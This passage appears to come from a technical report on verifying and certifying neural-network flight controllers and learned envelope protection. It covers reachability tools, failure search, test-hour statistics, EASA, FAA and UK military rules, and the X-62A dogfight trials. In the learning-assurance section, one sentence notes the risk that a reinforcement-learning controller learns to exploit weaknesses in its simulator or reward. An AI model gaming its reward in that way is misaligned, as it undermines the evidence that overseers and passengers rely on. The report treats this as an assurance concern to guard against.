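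1. Choose a set of starting states, such as every angle of attack from 9° to 10° combined with every pitch rate from 0 to 5°/s.
2. Calculate a set that contains every command the network could give in those states.
3. Use the aircraft model to calculate a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach before the next command.
4. Check that set against the limits, then repeat from step 2 until the end of the period.

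The exact sets have complicated shapes, so the tools enclose them in simpler shapes, such as boxes, which are slightly too large. If the enlarged set stays within the limits, so does the modelled aircraft. If it crosses a limit, the check is inconclusive, because the part outside may contain only states that the aircraft can never reach.

The excess can grow very quickly. Suppose the angle of attack is within 1° of its target, and the controller removes half of the error at each step. After one step, the true range of the error shrinks to ±0.5°. A tool that calculates the ranges of the error (±1°) and the correction (±0.5°) separately, then adds them, gets ±1.5° because it does not account for the fact that large corrections occur only with large errors. After ten steps, the true range is ±0.001° and the calculated range is ±58°.

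Better tools keep track of that link from step to step, but take more computing time. They can also cut the set into pieces and follow each one separately. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a tool that can cut the set partway through the flight as well as at the start. With 96 pieces in each case, the final set was 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than when the set was cut only at the start.

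They compared six tools, including their own, on problems from a 2025 competition. They used discrete time, in which the modelled state jumps from one moment to the next. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of the 2026 competition, which used the same 12 problems with continuous motion. The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025. Four of the problems concern aircraft or spacecraft with a single learned controller:

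| Problem | State variables | Period | Continuous motion | Discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation | Requirement fails |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Proved | Proved |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, one could not decide | No tool could decide |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool could decide | No tool could decide |

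The quadrotor results depended heavily on the tool. One tool proved the property in 33 s. Another took almost an hour and had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces. A third proved it only after shrinking the range of each of the six uncertain starting variables to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

A problem with few variables can still be hard to check. The docking problem has four variables and linear motion, but it runs for 40 steps and its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulated flights looked stable while the calculated set grew out of control. Most tools also failed to prove that a controller could balance a pole on a cart for 10 s, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps were the cause. The controller acts every 0.02 s, which makes 500 steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor.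 A learned flight controller may update just as often, as the network on van Hamersveld's drone did.

The training method can make a controller easier to check. The competition included two controllers for a robot that had to avoid an obstacle. The developers trained the first on individual states, as is usual, and the second on sets of states, to make it less sensitive to small differences. The same tool took 412 s to verify the first and 2.3 s to verify the second. Engineers who intend to prove something about a network therefore have good reason to plan for the proof before training.

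### When the verdict depends on the model

The airplane in the table has little in common with a real one. Its model includes all aerodynamic forces in the forces that the controller sets directly, so it cannot represent a stall. The starting states include angles exactly at the limit, which leaves the controller no room for error. The violation is real within the model, but an engineer could learn little from it about flight near an envelope boundary.

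The way a model represents time can change the result of a check. In one problem, a network has to bring a pendulum into a set range within half a second. Three tools proved that it does so when it issues a command every 0.05 s and the pendulum moves continuously between commands. A fourth tool, which modelled the network as responding continuously, found a violation. The requirement also failed in Akinwande and colleagues' discrete-time version of the problem.

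The pitch example shows how this can happen. If an aircraft's angle of attack is rising at 10°/s and the aircraft can slow the rise by 20°/s², the angle increases by another 2.5° after recovery begins. A discrete model with steps of 0.1 s holds the rate constant during each step, so it adds 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2°, a total of 3°. An aircraft that begins its recovery at 12.3° therefore peaks at 14.8° in continuous time, within the 15° limit, but at 15.3° in the discrete model, which exceeds it. Here the discrete model is too strict, but other approximations could be too lenient.

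The result of a check can also depend on what it assumes about the pilot. Another competition problem uses networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards another aircraft about 130 feet below and has to stay more than 100 feet above it for ten seconds. At an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved that it does if the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations allowed by the advice, but they found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one. Boeing's three-second assumption about pilots' responses to MCAS was a modelling choice of this kind.

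The same problem shows that a violation is not always the network's fault. At 28.5 feet per second, even with the strongest pull-up in the model, the aircraft is within 98 feet of the other after two seconds. It was outside the safe set from the start, so no advice could have passed the check.

Engineers can allow for an imperfect model by proving the property for a range of models. In the pitch example, they might assume that the available deceleration is anywhere from 15 to 20°/s². The proof still applies if flight tests then measure 17°/s², but not if they measure 14°/s². A wider range is more likely to include the real aircraft, but it enlarges the calculated sets, so the tool is less likely to give a conclusive result.

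### Searching for failures in simulation

When engineers cannot obtain a proof, they can look for failures. A program chooses the starting state, the gusts, the sensor faults and the pilot's commands, runs a simulated flight, and records the smallest margin from any limit. An optimiser then changes those choices to make the margin smaller, repeating until it finds a violation or runs out of time. Recording the margin is much more useful than recording only pass or fail. For example, if a gust after one second leaves a 3° margin and the same gust after two seconds leaves 2°, later gusts are worth trying.

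Random sampling has no such guidance. If one starting state in a million leads to a failure, 100,000 random flights have about a 90% chance of missing it. Trying the extremes first is an improvement that takes little computation. One competition tool set every uncertain variable of the airplane to its highest starting value and found a violation within seven commands, or 0.7 s of flight. The whole check took 2 s. The tool also calculated a set around the simulated path to account for the simulation's rounding and time-step errors.

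A search that finds no failures is still weak evidence of safety. An optimiser relies on the margin shrinking as it approaches a failure, but a network can fail in a small region without the margin shrinking nearby. The verification competition includes networks with failures planted where the usual search methods rarely find them, to catch tools that declare a network safe too easily.

Engineers can add the failures they find to the training data, but then they have to repeat the search on the retrained network. They can't use the proportion of failed flights as a failure rate, because the search concentrates on the worst conditions.

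### How many hours without a failure are enough?

Estimating a failure rate requires flights that represent normal use. If failures happen at a constant rate of *p* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent hours is e<sup>−*pn*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

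The same rule applies to separate test runs. Beirami and Islam's throttle network succeeded in all 20 runs under normal conditions, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%. If 1.5 million simulated encounters produced no failure, the upper bound would be 2 per million.

Civil regulators expect the most serious failures to occur no more than around once per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop about 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours, and any retraining would restart the count because the earlier hours were flown with the old network.

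No aircraft type comes close to this before entering service. Even if Qantas 72 had never happened, the 28 million hours flown by the A330 and A340 would have shown only that such pitch-downs happen less than about once in 9 million hours.

The hours also have to be independent, and for a network they often aren't. A thousand hours of steady cruise at nearly the same speed and weight repeat much the same test, so they provide almost no evidence about how the network will behave in a steep turn with ice on the wing.

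Simulation solves the problem of time. If 10,000 computers each run 100 times faster than real flight, they complete 3 billion flight hours in 125 days. Engineers can also skip the uneventful hours. Suppose a severe gust hits a slow aircraft once in 100,000 flight hours. To show that such gusts cause fewer than one failure in a billion flight hours, engineers need to show that fewer than one in 10,000 of them causes a failure. That takes 30,000 simulated gusts without a failure.

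This saving depends on two estimates that engineers can't check in the simulator. If severe gusts are ten times as common as they assumed, the bound on failures is ten times too low. The calculation also leaves out any dangerous conditions that nobody thought of.

More simulated hours also cannot correct a wrong model. If the simulator wrongly shows a safe recovery from a condition that the real aircraft meets once in a million hours, the aircraft's failure rate is at least one per million hours, even after a trillion simulated hours without a failure. Every simulated flight based on van Hamersveld's first measurement of lift would have repeated the error in that measurement.

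### Expanding the envelope in flight

Flight tests are the only check on the complete aircraft in real air. Test pilots begin well inside the envelope, where the model is most reliable and there is room to recover, and move outwards in small steps. At each point, engineers compare the aircraft's response with their prediction, and the pilots go further only if the two match. For example, if the nose comes down more slowly than predicted at an angle of attack of 10°, the engineers correct the model before anyone flies at 12°.

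Engineers can also extend the network's authority in steps, starting with predictions alone, as on the first R-Max flight, or with limited corrections, as on NASA's F-15. This lets them look for errors while a conventional control law or a pilot is still flying the aircraft.

Gradual expansion relies on the aircraft behaving similarly at neighbouring points in the envelope. Aerodynamic forces usually change smoothly with speed and angle, so an aircraft that responds well at Mach 0.70 and Mach 0.80 will probably respond well at Mach 0.75. The forces can change more abruptly in some regions, notably near the stall and close to the speed of sound, but engineers know where to expect this and take smaller steps there.

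A network has no physical law to keep it smooth. Three ReLUs are enough to hide an error between two test points:

200 max(0, *M* − 0.74) − 400 max(0, *M* − 0.75) + 200 max(0, *M* − 0.76)

This sum equals 2 at Mach 0.75 but is zero for Mach numbers *M* up to 0.74 and from 0.76 upwards. If a network added it to a correct angle-of-attack limit, the limit would be 2° too high at Mach 0.75, and tests at 0.70 and 0.80 would not detect the error. Training is unlikely to produce such a spike where there is plenty of data, but it doesn't rule one out. For one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found an input point where a change of no more than 0.05 altered the advice, and proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not.

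Verification can make the flight tests more informative. Suppose a verifier proves that the learned limit never changes by more than 20° per unit of Mach number. The limit at Mach 0.75 can then differ by at most 1° from its tested value at Mach 0.70. The spike, with a slope of 200, would fail that check. The proof has to cover the other inputs as well, because pilots cannot fly every combination. Ten values each of Mach number, weight, altitude and flap setting make 10,000 test points, or 500 flights at 20 points per flight.

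A limit on the slope is less useful for a learned controller. If the controller issues 50 commands a second, a slight difference in one command changes the aircraft state used to compute the next, and two flights that began almost alike may be far apart after a few seconds. Engineers then need either a closed-loop proof that covers the flights between the test points or more closely spaced test points.

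## What do civil aviation regulators require?

Civil regulators set the same safety targets for a learned function as for any other, but they have not settled how a manufacturer can show that a neural network meets them. EASA has proposed specifications for networks that learn from data and then assist or cooperate with people. The proposal leaves out reinforcement learning, which appears only in EASA's draft guidance. An industry standard for learned functions is also still a draft and excludes the most safety-critical functions.

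### Severity, probability and assurance levels

For large aeroplanes, the basic rule is number 25.1309, which the American and European codes share in much the same form. The worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it must be. Manufacturers rate each possible failure in a functional hazard assessment. The rating sets a probability limit and a development assurance level (DAL), which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the software and hardware. The usual figures are:

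| Rating | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller margins, discomfort or some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew close to its limits, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

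The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Dividing that tenth equally among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures allows each one to occur about once per billion flight hours. The rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

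These probabilities suit parts that fail at random. Software does not wear out, and a mistake in it produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. Regulators therefore do not accept an estimated failure rate for software and rely on its assurance level instead.

A neural network fits this division badly, because it is software but gives some wrong answers even when it works exactly as built. Suppose an aircraft comes close to its stalling angle once in 10,000 flight hours, and the network gives a false clearance in one of every 1,000 such cases. That makes one false clearance in 10 million hours, and if each led to a crash, the crash rate would be 100 times too high. A second protection that failed in no more than one of every 100 of these cases would bring the rate down to the limit, but only if its failures were independent of the network's, and the two could fail together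 if both read the same frozen vanes.

Regulators add special conditions for envelope protection, as they did for the A350 and the A321neo XLR. Most of these concern how the aircraft behaves, so they would apply to a network unchanged. The FAA has typically required protection to engage smoothly, to let the pilot change the flight path as needed, and to allow for gusts, rapid manoeuvres and sensor tolerances. When several limits act together, they must not interfere with each other in a dangerous way. A learned boundary with ripples, like the one a successor to DeepReach produced for a quadrotor, might fail the smoothness requirement, because the protection could switch on and off as the aircraft crossed each ripple.

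### Why engineers cannot trace weights to requirements

DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives for level A and 62 for level C. Engineers begin with a requirement, such as a maximum angle of attack, divide it into detailed requirements and write code for each. Reviewers then check that every requirement has been implemented, and that all the code traces back to a requirement so that the aircraft carries no unintended functions.

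At level C, the tests must also run every statement in the code. Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A neural network meets these test criteria too easily. The program for the network with 4,545 constants would consist of a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. Testing a single flight state would run every statement and almost certainly produce both outcomes of the only real decision, whether a number is negative. Engineers could therefore reach complete coverage with one test and still know almost nothing about the network's limit at Mach 0.8. That limit depends on the weights, and engineers can't trace the choice of 0.37 over 0.41 for a particular weight to any requirement.

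The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard to fill this gap. Their 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, explains that training produces a detailed design that people cannot directly understand or trace to the function's purpose. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

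A table of angle-of-attack limits avoids this problem even if a computer fills it in, because an engineer can look up each entry and compare it with a flight test. Manufacturers could therefore use a network on the ground to calculate the limits, check every result by another method, and install only the table on the aircraft. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that a tool might not need qualification (formal approval) if its users fully and independently verify its outputs.

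Storing a learned boundary as a table is probably the easiest way to get some benefit from it, because the aircraft carries no network. But this works only with few variables, because the table grows as fast as a Hamilton-Jacobi grid with each added variable and soon has too many entries to check by flight test.

### Who is in charge, the pilot or the network?

EASA classifies AI systems by their relationship with the people who use them:

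- Level 0: the system gathers or analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision.
- Level 1: it helps a person to obtain information, analyse it or decide.
- Level 2: it cooperates with a person and can act automatically under that person's oversight.
- Level 3: it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

A display that shows the pilot a learned boundary belongs in Level 1. A protection law that uses the same boundary with soft limits fits Level 2, because it acts automatically but the pilot can overrule it.

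A hard limit is more difficult to classify because the pilot on board cannot override it and may have no time to switch it off, as on Qantas 72. By EASA's descriptions, a hard limit that depends on a network could count as Level 3 even in an ordinary airliner. EASA's warning that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough supports treating it as Level 3. But conventional hard limits have long operated in aircraft that regulators regard as flown by their pilots. Manufacturers would have to settle the question with EASA early, because its proposed specifications do not go above Level 2.

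### Learning assurance

Learning assurance is EASA's counterpart to the development assurance that ordinary software needs, as *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, explains. Much of the evidence concerns data and training instead of code. In outline, engineers have to:

1. Define the intended function, the required performance and the operational design domain.
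2. Show that the data are correct, complete and representative of that domain.
3. Train the network and keep control of every version of the data and the model.
4. Show that the trained network performs well on data it has not seen, and that disturbed or abnormal inputs do not upset it.
5. Install it on the aircraft's computer and check it again there.

The last step matters because the installed network may differ slightly from the one engineers trained. For example, an 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so a computer that stores angles over a range of 51° in 8 bits must round them to the nearest 0.2°. A network that passed its tests with exact angles might fail them after this rounding.

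For a learned boundary, the second step is probably the hardest, because labels from a simulation are only as accurate as the simulator. The evidence must therefore also cover the simulator, and a flight test may not reveal the simulator's errors, as van Hamersveld's first measurement of lift showed.

Reinforcement learning makes this step even harder because there is no fixed set of examples to inspect. The controller produces its own data by flying in the simulator, and the data change as it learns. Engineers would have to justify the simulator, the reward and the range of situations covered in training, and show that the controller did not learn to exploit a weakness in any of them.

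EASA also expects developers to explain their systems at a level that suits the user and the situation. The European pilots' association ECA, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, goes further and considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. This objection is strongest in accident investigation, because investigators need a rule they can read, as they had after Qantas 72. It is weaker during an emergency, when no crew has time to read an explanation. The Lufthansa crew needed to know which units to switch off, and developers could supply that instruction with a network even if nobody could interpret its weights.

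### The operational design domain

Engineers first describe the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system will work. They then describe the operational design domain, which applies only to the learned component. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines operational design domains by the data the component will receive, and contrasts this approach with the one used for driverless cars.

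The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show how much a definition has to contain. It has to give ranges for the five inputs: a distance of up to 60,760 feet, two angles covering every direction, a speed of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the network's own aircraft, and a speed of 0 to 1,200 for the other one. It also has to include the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, because these determine which of the 45 networks should be used. Finally, it has to specify that there is only one other aircraft and how accurately the sensors measure its position. With two other aircraft, the advice could be wrong even if all five inputs were in range.

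For a learned angle-of-attack boundary on an aircraft with a 15° limit, part of the definition might look like this:

| Condition | Illustrative range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −5 to 22° | Gusts and fast manoeuvres can carry the aircraft past 15° |
| Pitch rate | −15 to 15°/s | A rising angle needs an earlier recovery |
| Mach number | 0.2 to 0.86 | The limiting angle falls as Mach number rises |
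| Ice on the wing | None, or up to a stated thickness | Ice lowers the stalling angle |
| Angle-of-attack vanes | At least two working | The network cannot correct a reading it has no means to doubt |

The domain has to be larger than the envelope that the network protects. A strong gust could take an aircraft from its 15° limit to 20°. A network trained only on angles up to 15° would then have to protect the aircraft at an angle it had not been trained on.

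Designers could add a monitor that switches the network off outside its domain, like the one DLR tested on a drone. But if the network provides envelope protection, the crew would lose that protection in an unusual state, as the crew of Air France 447 did. The aircraft would need a simpler protection that still worked in such states.

A wide domain also needs a lot of data. Dividing the ranges of five variables into ten bands each gives 100,000 combinations. A million examples spread evenly would put ten in each combination, but recordings of routine flights would leave most combinations empty.

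### Monitoring in service and learning in flight

EASA suggests that regulators ask how an operator will detect declining performance, cyber threats, misuse, unexpected behaviour and data drift (a gradual change in the inputs). Drift could begin when an airline moves its aircraft to hotter airports or fits a new type of sensor. Monitoring can detect such changes quickly because every flight provides inputs.

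False clearances take much longer to find. If a fleet flies 10 million hours a year and comes close to the learned boundary once every 100,000 hours, it produces 100 useful cases a year. Even if the network is right in all of them, engineers can be 95% confident only that it is wrong in fewer than about 3% of such cases. Monitoring in service can therefore only supplement the evidence gathered before approval.

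A network that learns in flight is harder to approve than a fixed one. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. According to *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, the FAA warns that learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade their performance and make them less safe than they were originally. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE excludes learning systems.

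This exclusion covers the networks on the R-Max helicopter and NASA's F-15, but not networks like those of Norouzi and colleagues, which have fixed weights and adjust the envelope for damage. Manufacturers could also collect data in service and retrain a network on the ground, but they would then have to check the new version as a changed product.

### Where the European rules stand

EASA is turning the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act into aviation rules. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. The terms of reference for EASA's task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into a general framework and later changes to the rules for each part of aviation, including the initial airworthiness of aircraft.

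EASA published the general framework as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA intends to extend it to reinforcement learning later. Comments closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal, which will apply the framework to individual parts of aviation. EASA had planned that proposal for 2026.

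Reinforcement learning and Level 3 appear in a separate document, Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence. EASA released it on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 12 August (EASA, 2026). Concept papers are guidance, not law. EASA described the objectives in the previous issue, from March 2024, as usable but not yet definitive.

| Function | NPA 2025-07 | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 |
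|---|---|---|---|
| Learned boundary on a display, with fixed weights | Covered at Level 1 | Covered | Covered up to assurance level C |
| Learned boundary that drives a hard limit, with fixed weights | Training method covered, but the function may count as Level 3 | Covered | Covered up to assurance level C |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

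The table applies to a boundary network trained on labelled examples. A network like DeepReach is trained without labels to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and does not fit neatly into either supervised or unsupervised learning. Its developers would have to agree with the regulator on what counts as its training data.

Engineers who tried to avoid the restriction on reinforcement learning by training a second network to copy the commands of one trained that way would still have to show that the original controller was right, or check every command in some other way. The copy's training would be supervised, because it would learn from labelled examples, but learning assurance requires evidence that the labels are correct. Here each label is the command of a controller that nobody has approved. Copying a conventional controller, as the network on Findeisen's simulated drone did, is easier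 to defend.

While the rules are unfinished, EASA handles individual projects through special conditions. The first, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), followed proposals to build trained neural networks into aircraft systems. It covers smaller aeroplanes and requires the applicant to meet each applicable objective in EASA's first concept paper, which dealt only with Level 1. A manufacturer can therefore begin a certification project today, but would have to agree on much of the evidence with EASA during the project.

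### The industry standard and its limit on severity

ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324, is meant to be used with the existing standards for systems and software. The first issue will cover only networks that are trained by supervised learning and do not change in service. It will not apply if the hazard assessment requires a development assurance level above C. This excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, unless the design of the whole system allows a lower level for the learned part.

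The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and in August 2025 was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and lists a report on reinforcement learning with a target date of 30 June 2027. That report will analyse what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning systems, so an agreed method for approving them will take longer.

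The draft standard's limit at level C would normally rule out a neural network for a protection law that can push the nose down near the ground, because such a law could destroy the aircraft and so would need level A. But the limit works only if the hazard assessment is right. A failure of MCAS was rated "major", which corresponds to level C, so the draft standard would have accepted a neural network doing the same job with the same rating.

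Run-time assurance can lower the level required of the network. ARP4754, the general guideline for developing aircraft systems, allows one part to have a lower level if a second, independent part would also have to fail before a catastrophe. With a safety filter at level A, the network it supervises could be at level C. A controller trained on labelled examples could then fall within the scope of the draft standard, provided the regulator accepted the filter as independent.

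This does not help if the network supplies the filter's boundary, because a false clearance would then pass through the filter and no other part would catch it. A filter at level A therefore needs a boundary that engineers have computed or checked by conventional means.

EASA may also lower the assurance level required of a system that makes flying safer overall. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, the level could drop by one step, unless the system's failure would be catastrophic. If EASA keeps this idea, it might help a network that warns of a stall more than one that can cause a dive.

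### The FAA's position

The FAA has set out principles but no detailed specifications comparable to EASA's proposal. Its 2024 roadmap makes the designer and the developer responsible for meeting the safety requirements. When the roadmap appeared, Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA expected to issue a policy statement towards the end of that year, in which it would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a path to certification early. The FAA also said it would take part directly in projects using AI because they were novel or unusual.

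In July 2026, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, described both the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance. A manufacturer in the United States therefore has to negotiate with the FAA, project by project, over what evidence to provide. Manufacturers in Europe have to do the same with EASA, but they have more published material to start from.

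Research has not resolved this either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024, finds great potential in learned flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

### What civil authorities have approved

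No civil regulator appears to have certified a machine-learned function with authority over an aircraft's flight controls. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, AI in commercial aviation supports operations and decisions but does not yet fly the aircraft.

The known candidate nearest to certification is a system that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, thought such a system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service. EASA's September 2026 conference paper does not mention an approval, but this is weak evidence of a delay because the paper lists documents and research rather than certified products.

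Even if EASA has approved it, the traffic detector would be a limited precedent for envelope protection. If it misses another aircraft, the pilot can still look out of the window or hear a warning from air traffic control, and a false alarm distracts the crew somewhat. An error in a learned protection law, however, may move the control surfaces before the crew knows anything is wrong.

Collision avoidance provides a different precedent, for logic that no engineer wrote by hand. In ACAS Xa, a successor to the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, an optimisation program worked out the best advice for each situation and stored the results in tables. Standards bodies published requirements for ACAS Xa in 2018. Optimisation also produces a neural network's weights, but each table entry, unlike a weight, applies to a known situation, so engineers can find a wrong entry and correct it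 without changing the others.

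## What do military authorities require, and what have they flown?

Military authorities can let a learned controller fly long before a civil regulator would certify it, because the armed service that operates the aircraft can accept some of the risk itself and restrict where and how the aircraft flies. Since December 2022, the US Air Force has flown learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, with a conventional safety system and a human pilot each able to take control. The flights are good evidence that this arrangement works, but they reveal little about the controllers themselves because the Air Force does not appear to have published how often the safety system intervened.

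### Who accepts the risk

The US armed forces assess the airworthiness of their own aircraft using a handbook called MIL-HDBK-516, whereas a civil manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that does not operate the aircraft. Edition C of the handbook, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, is "for guidance only and cannot be cited as a requirement".

If an aircraft misses one of the handbook's criteria, the shortfall becomes a risk to be assessed and accepted. Under an older bulletin from the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness, a technical authority identifies these risks when issuing a type certificate or a flight release. For flight tests, an instruction from the Air Force Research Laboratory (2017) allows the official who approves the test to accept the risk after an independent assessment.

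The Air Force published MIL-HDBK-516D on 29 May 2026. According to *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), the handbook separates the checks that engineers need before flight testing from those that can follow. This could suit a learned controller, because engineers might show before flight testing that a separate safety system can always take over, then collect the evidence about the network in flight.

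A risk that is acceptable for a few test flights may not be acceptable for a fleet. If a controller would lose one aircraft per 1,000 flight hours, a 20-hour test programme has a 2% chance of a loss, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 200 hours a year, would lose about 200 of them every year. The Air Force expects to field more than a thousand uncrewed "collaborative combat aircraft", so the fleet-wide risk matters too.

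### British guidance on AI in flight controls

British guidance deals with neural networks more directly. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment subject to MRP design* (2025) covers AI in any system that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The Military Aviation Authority (2024) had already noted that the technology was developing too fast for standards to keep up.

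The 2025 notice treats a network like any other component, in that engineers have to assure it to the level the risk demands. But the authority does not think anyone can yet prescribe how to do this without protection elsewhere in the design. For early uses it recommends:

- a suitable training method, such as supervised learning from large, high-quality data sets;
- a model that stays fixed in service;
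- a defined operational design domain;
- safety monitors, developed by traditional methods, that bound the behaviour of the whole system.

A learned boundary with fixed weights fits this list well. The notice does not forbid a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but developers would have to justify using one. Networks that learn in flight would face "significant certification challenges".

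The Ministry of Defence also has a general AI policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which it calls its principal framework for the subject. The aviation authority singles out reliability, one of the policy's five ethical principles, as especially relevant to air safety. Engineers must set performance targets for the conditions in which the network will operate and show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

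Where a network replaces existing software or a human decision, the target may be performance that is "globally at least equivalent". This target would need careful wording for envelope protection, because a network that prevented ten stalls for every one it caused could be better overall and still introduce a danger that the old protection law did not have.

Most of this resembles the civil approach, and the notice refers applicants to EASA's guidance and to the draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE. The military approach differs when an applicant can't show compliance because no suitable standard exists. The operator can still argue from basic principles in the air system safety case, using trials, tests and analysis, as long as it keeps looking in service for evidence that the system is unsafe. The authority accepts that nobody can test a network in every foreseeable condition,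 so the design has to tolerate some wrong outputs. It also wants the safety case to include the uncertainty in any estimate of risk.

### The X-62A under Air Combat Evolution

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop software that could fly dogfights. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew their own software on the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16.

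The controllers learned in simulation, where at first they could overload the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the team added structural limits before the live flights. The Department of Defense said in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) that the team had trained and tested the controllers for flight envelope protection "in advance of formal verification methods".

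The ACE controllers probably sent the X-62A commands such as load factor and roll rate, and left the control surfaces to conventional software. They used the same onboard interface as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), who in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* sent the aircraft a load factor and a roll rate and let its existing computers work out how to move the control surfaces. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) simulated the X-62A with a neural network that set load factor, roll rate and throttle.

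Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. An engagement ended if the aircraft broke either limit. The aircraft also had a much older system of "safety trips", which the Air Force had proved in the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, this system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot.

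The safety pilots could also disengage the controller themselves, but they would not always have had time. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the dogfighting aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they could have covered the distance in 1.1 s. To prepare, the team flew defensive manoeuvres before it tried nose-to-nose attacks.

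### Changing the software between flights

Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that they could load new software while the aircraft waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions in the air.

The X-62A team could change its controllers quickly because it left the safety trips unchanged. An official quoted in an Air Force Research Laboratory account says the trips allowed engineers to update a controller from flight data and fly it again within hours. This would be almost impossible in civil certification, where a retrained network counts as a changed product. The military handbook also tells engineers to apply its criteria whenever an aircraft's design changes.

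Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every one of these tests had been rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. That rating would not apply to the same software without the trips and the pilots.

Between flights, engineers also corrected a fault that had little to do with the flight envelope. Pilots found the controller too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot, and suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance. Shield AI added the rule to the training and says that precision and safety improved at the next tests, but gives no figures.

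### A gentler filter on the same aircraft

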